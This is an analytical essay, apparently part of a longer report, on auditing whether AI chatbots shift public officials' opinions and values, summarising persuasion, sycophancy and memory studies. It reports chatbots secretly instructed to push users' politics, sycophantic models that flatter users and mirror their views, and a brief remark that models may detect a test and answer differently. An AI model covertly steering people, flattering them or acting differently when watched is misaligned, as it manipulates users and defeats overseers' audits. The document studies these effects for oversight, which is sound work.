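In an early study, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI writing assistant biased for or against social media. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with the assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion. The research paper, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), described the shift as probably temporary.

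In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues set a task closer to an official's work. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then submitted a final version. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral.

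People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when it opposed their own, after an average of about five exchanges. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as safety or fairness. Someone checking the conversation logs for false statements could easily have missed the bias.

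Only 54 percent of the participants who had a biased chatbot recognised the bias. Those who did were influenced about as much as those who didn't, although Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

In a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues had people write short essays while an AI tool suggested how to continue their sentences. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and some received suggestions that favoured it. In the other, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms.

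In both experiments, opinions moved towards the tool's position. In the first, the difference was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list. Yet most participants denied that the tool had influenced them, and roughly three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

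About 30 percent of the people who had the tool in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. If they had been officials, an auditor searching their writing for copied text would have found no sign of the tool's influence.

Other recent results on whether people notice an AI's influence are more mixed. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a participant's background and values, 59 percent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 percent when it did not. Participants who received tailored arguments also reported feeling more influenced, although they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Wang and colleagues found the more familiar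 pattern among shoppers, who said they preferred customer reviews but often underestimated the effect of the AI summaries.

People can also credit a chatbot with more influence than it has. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Suspicion may sometimes protect people, however. On economic questions, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

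None of these experiments tested ministers. Officials usually know more about their subject than online volunteers know about fracking, and they have colleagues who argue with them. Several of the experiments also used chatbots that researchers had deliberately biased, so the size of the shifts is a poor guide to how much an ordinary chatbot influences an official. The experiments are better evidence that people can misjudge whether a chatbot influenced them, either by missing an effect or by seeing one that wasn't there.

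### What an official's denial is worth

If people often fail to notice influence, influenced officials will deny it almost as often as uninfluenced ones. Suppose an investigator puts the probability of influence at 27 percent, as in the Pennsylvania example, and that 90 percent of influenced officials and 95 percent of uninfluenced ones would deny it. These numbers are invented too. A denial would then lower the probability only to 26 percent. An admission would be more informative, though an official might blame a chatbot for an unpopular decision.

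An official's denial that a chatbot influenced a decision is even less reliable when made long afterwards, because people can forget which ideas came from the chatbot. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and to write a sentence about each. Participants used a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. A week later, people who had done everything themselves identified the source of the idea correctly about 92 percent of the time. When the idea had come from the chatbot but they had written the sentence themselves, they were correct about 38 percent of the time.

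Officials who take an idea from a chatbot and write it up in their own words may later remember the idea as theirs, and a journalist may not ask about it until a year later. People also make the opposite mistake of crediting the chatbot with their own ideas. When they had thought of an idea themselves and used the chatbot only to write about it, they identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time.

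A denial is much more credible if a dated document supports it. Shapiro's administration could publish the date of the chat and any earlier draft that contained the zoning proposals. It could also state whether the employee had worked on the plan. WPSU's report of the denial includes none of this.

An investigator who interviews an official should do so early, and should ask what the official remembers before showing the log. They can then go through the log together. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant, offers a model for this second step. In the study, 19 participants watched replays of their own writing sessions and explained what they had been thinking. This method could still encourage an official to invent a tidy explanation, so the unaided account should come first.

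Asking officials specific questions is likely to work better than asking whether the chatbot "influenced" anything. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked clinicians after each case about eight ways in which AI might have affected their thinking. Those who had received a treatment recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had given them an initial plan or had made them second-guess their own. An official could answer similar questions without having to say that the chatbot made the decision.

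Mor Naaman, a researcher on the *Science Advances* study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI. Officials could do the same before an important decision and file the dated note. If the health minister's note from 28 February already proposed sharing staff between hospitals, the chatbot she consulted on 1 March could not have given her the idea.

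## Looking for a lasting change in an official's views

A dated note can show what an official thought before one decision, but not whether two years of daily conversations with a chatbot have lastingly changed what the official cares about. Nobody appears to have published an audit of an official's chat logs for such value drift, so an auditor would have to borrow methods from experiments on volunteers and studies of ordinary users.

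### What counts as value drift

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) distinguish values from attitudes in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. An attitude concerns one thing, such as a bill on police cameras. A value is a goal that applies in many situations, such as privacy or public safety. Its rank among a person's other values is what matters, and that rank usually changes slowly, over years. An official who changes her mind about one bill has changed an attitude. An auditor would need to see her views move the same way on several subjects, such as cameras, medical records and border checks, before suspecting drift in her values.

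*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state that would not typically arise without the AI. That last condition is hard to check, because nobody can observe how the same official's views would have developed without a chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, gives an example that helps separate drift from changes that resemble it. Someone has to decide whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead them into thinking the land is degraded scrub. It could lead them to put economic needs above the environment even though they know what the forest is worth. Or they could ask it to write their public comment because they are short of time.

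Suppose a councillor who opposed a development now supports it. If she changed her mind because she wrongly believes the land is scrub, her values are the same, and a survey of the endangered species there would probably change her mind back. If a chatbot now writes all her public comments, she has delegated more work, but her aims may be the same. The change looks more like drift if she knows about the species and has gradually stopped caring about them.

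A change of mind for good reasons is harder to tell from drift, because the chatbot may have supplied the reasons. The councillor might come to favour the development after a long conversation about the shortage of homes. It counts in her favour if she can explain her reasons, has heard the best objections and would be happy for voters to know how she reached her view. But people can also give good reasons for opinions they picked up without noticing. An auditor who calls one change reasonable and another drift is partly judging the opinions. It would be safer to report how far the official moved, when, and what came before, and let voters decide whether the change was an improvement.

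### The baseline and the coded log

The audit starts with what the official said and did before first using a chatbot. Suppose the official is a member of parliament who sits on a home affairs committee. The auditor collects her speeches, votes and interviews from that period. Two people score each passage, without knowing its date, from 1 (privacy always comes first) to 7 (security always comes first). They later score her more recent statements the same way.

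Unscripted remarks are the best evidence of whether an MP's views have changed. Staff write many speeches, and once the MP adopts a chatbot, it may write some of them too, so a later speech might reflect the chatbot's habits rather than her opinions. Votes are also weaker evidence, because parties tell their members how to vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found that AI's effects on people's attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on their behaviour, such as signing a petition. The MP's views could therefore have changed even if her voting record hasn't.

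The auditor then codes the MP's prompts for three things.

| What to code | Invented prompt | What else could change it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | "I think cameras on every street are worth it." | A new bill, or an attack in the news |
| Request for judgment rather than fact | "Should privacy or safety matter more here?" | A promotion that brings harder decisions |
| Challenge to an answer | "That ignores people the cameras misidentify." | A better model that makes fewer mistakes |

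An official's request to draft a speech supporting more cameras does not count as a stance, since she may be preparing for a debate or testing the other side's case.

Chatbot users rarely state clear opinions, even when they discuss politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to code the users' messages in 4.3 million public conversations and found that 3.9 percent of the conversations touched on politics. In the largest of the three collections, only 8.2 percent of the political conversations contained an explicit opinion. At that rate, an MP who had 500 conversations about policy in a year would state an opinion in about 41 of them, or fewer than one a week. Politicians may well be more opinionated than the average user, but an auditor who divides the log by subject and month will still have little to score.

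The coding is also imprecise. Zu's main model agreed with human coders 85 percent of the time on whether a message was political, but only 64 percent of the time on what the user wanted. Zu considers the labels good enough to describe large groups and urges caution about individual messages. A drift audit examines one official, so a person should read every passage that a finding depends on.

To rate requests for judgment, the auditor could adapt a four-level scale from Sharma and colleagues. At the lowest level, the chatbot helps users clarify their own values. At the "mild" level, users occasionally ask its opinion but still decide for themselves. At the "moderate" level, they regularly treat it as the arbiter of right and wrong, and at the "severe" level, they systematically hand moral judgment over to it. The model that applied the researchers' scales came within one level of the human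 rating more than 95 percent of the time. This is a loose standard for a four-level scale because it accepts a "moderate" rating for a "mild" case.

### An MP who moves further than her colleagues

Finally, the auditor compares the MP with similar colleagues who did not use the chatbot. Ideally, these colleagues belong to the same party, have served about as long and started with about the same views.

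Suppose the MP scored 3.0 before she used the chatbot and 4.2 two years later, a move of 1.2 points towards security. Over the same period her colleagues moved 0.9 points on average. Whatever moved them probably moved her too, which leaves 0.3 points to explain. An auditor who looked only at the MP would have attributed all 1.2 points to the chatbot, four times as much.

Even the 0.3-point difference may have nothing to do with the chatbot, because the colleagues will not all have moved by exactly 0.9 points. If their individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, then without any chatbot about 27 percent of them moved at least 0.3 points more than the average, and the MP's result would be unremarkable.

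Several things other than the chatbot could also explain the change, most obviously events. Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 American presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of American users' political conversations that contained an opinion rose by 8.5 percentage points, with no clear change among users elsewhere. An event can also affect the MP more than colleagues, for example a terrorist attack in the MP's own constituency.

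A new adviser who favours tougher policing might brief the MP, write her speeches and even type prompts from her account. The auditor can check whether the MP's views or style of prompting changed when the adviser arrived. To allow for party pressure, the auditor can look at subjects on which her party has no agreed position.

Model updates are harder to deal with, because a new model may give different answers, which may lead the official to ask different questions. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in the users, or in who left ratings, and an auditor with one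 MP's log would have far less data than they did.

The comparison can also hide a real effect. Colleagues who never use a chatbot themselves may read briefings written by one, and they talk to the MP. The 0.9 points would then include some of the chatbot's influence, and 0.3 would be an underestimate.

### When the chatbot follows the official

Sycophantic chatbots shift their answers toward the user's views, so when an official's views change for other reasons, it can look as if the chatbot changed them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight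 models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed ones. The models' answers also moved toward the user's politics when the user was described as liberal or conservative.

If an attack makes the MP tougher on security, her wording will probably become tougher, and the chatbot's answers may follow. The log will then show both changing, but an auditor can score the prompts and outputs separately for each month to see which changed first. If her prompts changed in March and the outputs in April, the chatbot was probably responding to her prompts. If the outputs changed straight after a model update while her wording stayed the same, and her own statements shifted some months later, it is more plausible that the chatbot influenced her.

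A chatbot that only follows an official's views can still do harm by making her more certain of them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to argue that this can happen even to someone who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

A simpler calculation shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose the MP thinks there is a 60 percent chance that cameras reduce crime. She assumes that the chatbot will agree with her 70 percent of the time if she is right and 30 percent of the time if she is wrong. Each time it agrees, she should multiply her odds by 70/30. After three separate agreements, her confidence rises from 60 percent to 78, then 89, then 95. If the chatbot in fact agrees with everyone, her confidence should have stayed at 60 percent.

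Experiments have found similar effects on real people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, and an ordinary chatbot raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies about a personal conflict raised people's ratings of how right they were by about 1.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.5 points. An auditor should therefore score both the direction of the MP's view and how strongly the MP holds it.

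### How long the effects last

Most experiments on AI and opinion involve a single conversation, and most of the effects fade. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend anything or promote any value. The others read a fixed AI-written summary. Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. By the next dilemma, which they handled without AI, the difference was close to zero.

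This is useful evidence that a chatbot can change people's priorities without arguing for anything, but the change lasted less than half an hour, so it is not evidence of drift.

Other researchers have waited longer before measuring the effects. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who talked to a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think felt warmer towards Republicans, but only about 21 percent of the effect remained after a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that the only effect of its AI conversations to last until the second survey was on how far people thought their own party's supporters stood from them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade British adults, and 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained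 after a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation about a political issue. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining effect is small, but it came from one conversation with a median length of 14 minutes.

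One study found no fading. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young people rate how immoral certain acts were and then discuss them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, and it was 7.0 two weeks later. Conversations on unrelated subjects did not change the ratings. But the sample was small, and because people rated the same acts again, the result is evidence about particular judgments rather than the broader moral values in the paper's title.

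Studies of repeated use are closer to an official's situation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some of the chatbots had a memory of earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that turning off a chatbot's memory would prevent long-run effects. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have changed without one.

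*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a comparison group used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family. They did not become significantly more certain of their views or less humble about them, which counts against the fear that weeks of flattery inevitably make people overconfident.

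A change in whom an official turns to may matter more than a change in her views. A minister who finds the chatbot more understanding than her civil servants might consult them less and hear fewer objections. Auditors might find signs of this in her diary, but not in the chat log. In a separate test, 54.6 percent of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones, so an official who can choose a chatbot's style may well choose a flattering one.

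### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant exchanges, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated whether each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, which the researchers call "disempowerment potential". Anthropic describes a case as severe when the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's judgment.

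Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was rarer, but appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those on society and culture, but under 1 percent of those on software. In the value-judgment cases, users commonly asked for moral verdicts and rarely argued with them.

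The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but no case of a distorted value judgment. This last result is weak reassurance, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have drifted may never notice.

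The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track anyone's views over time. Officials probably discuss policy more, and romantic crises less, than the average consumer does. The study's rating scales are more useful to an auditor than its published rates, which can't be used to estimate how many officials' views have drifted.

### How small effects could add up

Officials' expertise, their colleagues' objections and the positions they have already taken in public give them some protection against a chatbot's influence. But unlike the volunteers in these experiments, they may use a chatbot for years, and a new conversation can renew an effect before it has faded.

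If 40 percent of an effect remains after 30 days, roughly as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and the effect fades by the same proportion each day, it loses about 3 percent a day. If each day's conversations also push the MP 0.01 points towards security, the total shift grows until the amount lost each day equals the amount added. This happens at 0.01 ÷ 0.03, or about 0.33 points. Daily pushes too small for most experiments to detect could therefore account for the whole unexplained 0.3 points in her case.

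The calculation assumes that every day's push has the same size and direction. If the chatbot favours security on Monday and privacy on Tuesday, most of the effect cancels out. Real effects may also fade quickly at first and slowly later. If the MP stopped using the chatbot, the 0.33 would shrink to about 0.13 within a month, so the change in her views would last only while she kept using it. That would still matter to voters if an official used a chatbot throughout a term in office.

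### Testing the chatbot for a consistent slant

Small pushes add up only if they point the same way, so the auditor should test the chatbot as well as the official. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a scoring method that an auditor could adapt. A model compares an answer with a left-wing and a right-wing reference answer, then places it on a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing). It scores helpfulness separately, so that an evasive answer doesn't pass as a balanced one. For the MP, one reference answer would favour privacy and the other security.

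The auditor should ask each question in both sides' vocabulary. Suppose the answers average 3.8 towards security with the MP's wording and 2.4 with the opposite wording. Their midpoint is 3.1, close to balanced, so the chatbot is mostly following her wording. If the averages are instead 3.8 and 3.6, the chatbot has a consistent slant that her wording does not explain.

The auditor can also replay the official's prompts on other companies' models, running each one many times because answers vary. If only her chatbot leans towards security, it is more likely to have influenced her. If they all do, the cause may be her prompts or a slant the models share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people's priorities in much the same direction. An auditor who compared only the three models would have seen little difference and missed the effect, which showed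 up only in a comparison with people who had not talked to a chatbot.

A replay works best with the first prompt of each conversation. The official wrote later prompts in response to the original chatbot's answers, so they may make no sense after a different answer.

Models sometimes detect a test and may then answer differently. Two hundred paired questions about privacy look like a test. The auditor can reduce this risk by using the MP's real prompts and mixing them with routine requests. The original outputs in her log are even better evidence, because the chatbot produced them in ordinary use.

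### Periods without the chatbot

The MP could stop using the chatbot for three months to see whether her views move back. If they do, the change was not lasting, and the chatbot was probably sustaining it. If her views stay where they are, she may have drifted permanently or changed her mind for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A pause is therefore a better test of continuing influence than of lasting drift.

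A parliament or department could learn more by introducing a chatbot in stages. Suppose it chooses 20 of 40 officials by lot to start in January and has the rest wait a year. Events, party pressure and staff changes should then affect both groups about equally. If individual changes again have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone would move the first group's average at least 0.3 points further towards security than the second's about 3 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a single MP. The trial would show whether the chatbot changes officials' views on average, but not which officials it influenced. Those waiting would also have to avoid using chatbots through private accounts.

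### Screening 100 officials

A government might prefer to test all its officials and investigate those who look suspicious. Suppose 5 officials out of 100 have drifted, and a test catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95. On average, the test flags 4 officials who have drifted and 9.5 who have not, so only about 30 percent of those flagged have drifted.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common drift is. If 1 official in 100 had drifted, only about 7 percent of the officials the same test flagged would actually have drifted. The test is better at clearing people. If 5 in 100 had drifted, only about 1 percent of those it passed would have drifted.

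A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first test codes the log, and the second, equally accurate, scores interviews. Of the 13.5 people the first test flagged, the second would flag 3.2 who had drifted and about 1 who had not, so about 77 percent of its flags would be correct. It would also wrongly clear another official who had drifted. The improvement is smaller if the same event causes errors in both tests, as a terrorist attack easily could. A flag is therefore a reason for the independent reviewer to read the log and talk to the official, but it is a poor basis for a public accusation.

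### Officials who know about the audit

Officials who know what the auditor counts can alter the results without changing how they think. If the auditor treats challenging the chatbot as a healthy sign, an official can type "are you sure?" after every answer. If the auditor counts requests for the chatbot's judgment, an official can ask what a thoughtful colleague would recommend instead. Officials may also move more sensitive questions to a private phone or an aide's account.

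An auditor could look for a jump in challenges in the week of the announcement, or keep the coding rules secret until the audit is over. Logs from before the announcement are the least distorted, but the officials did not expect anyone to examine them for changes in their views. Using those logs without consent would be hard to justify unless the law already allowed it.

Being audited might also reduce drift. Officials who expect their conversations to be read may question a chatbot more carefully, much as the Federal Reserve's newer committee members prepared better for meetings when the transcripts would be published. But a drift audit could make officials conform, as those members did, because it flags people who move away from their old positions and from their colleagues. An MP who has changed her mind about cameras for good reasons might keep quiet about it, particularly if her opponents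 could quote the score at the next election. A parliament could reduce that risk by giving her the result privately first and publishing only totals for groups, unless the reviewer found wrongdoing.
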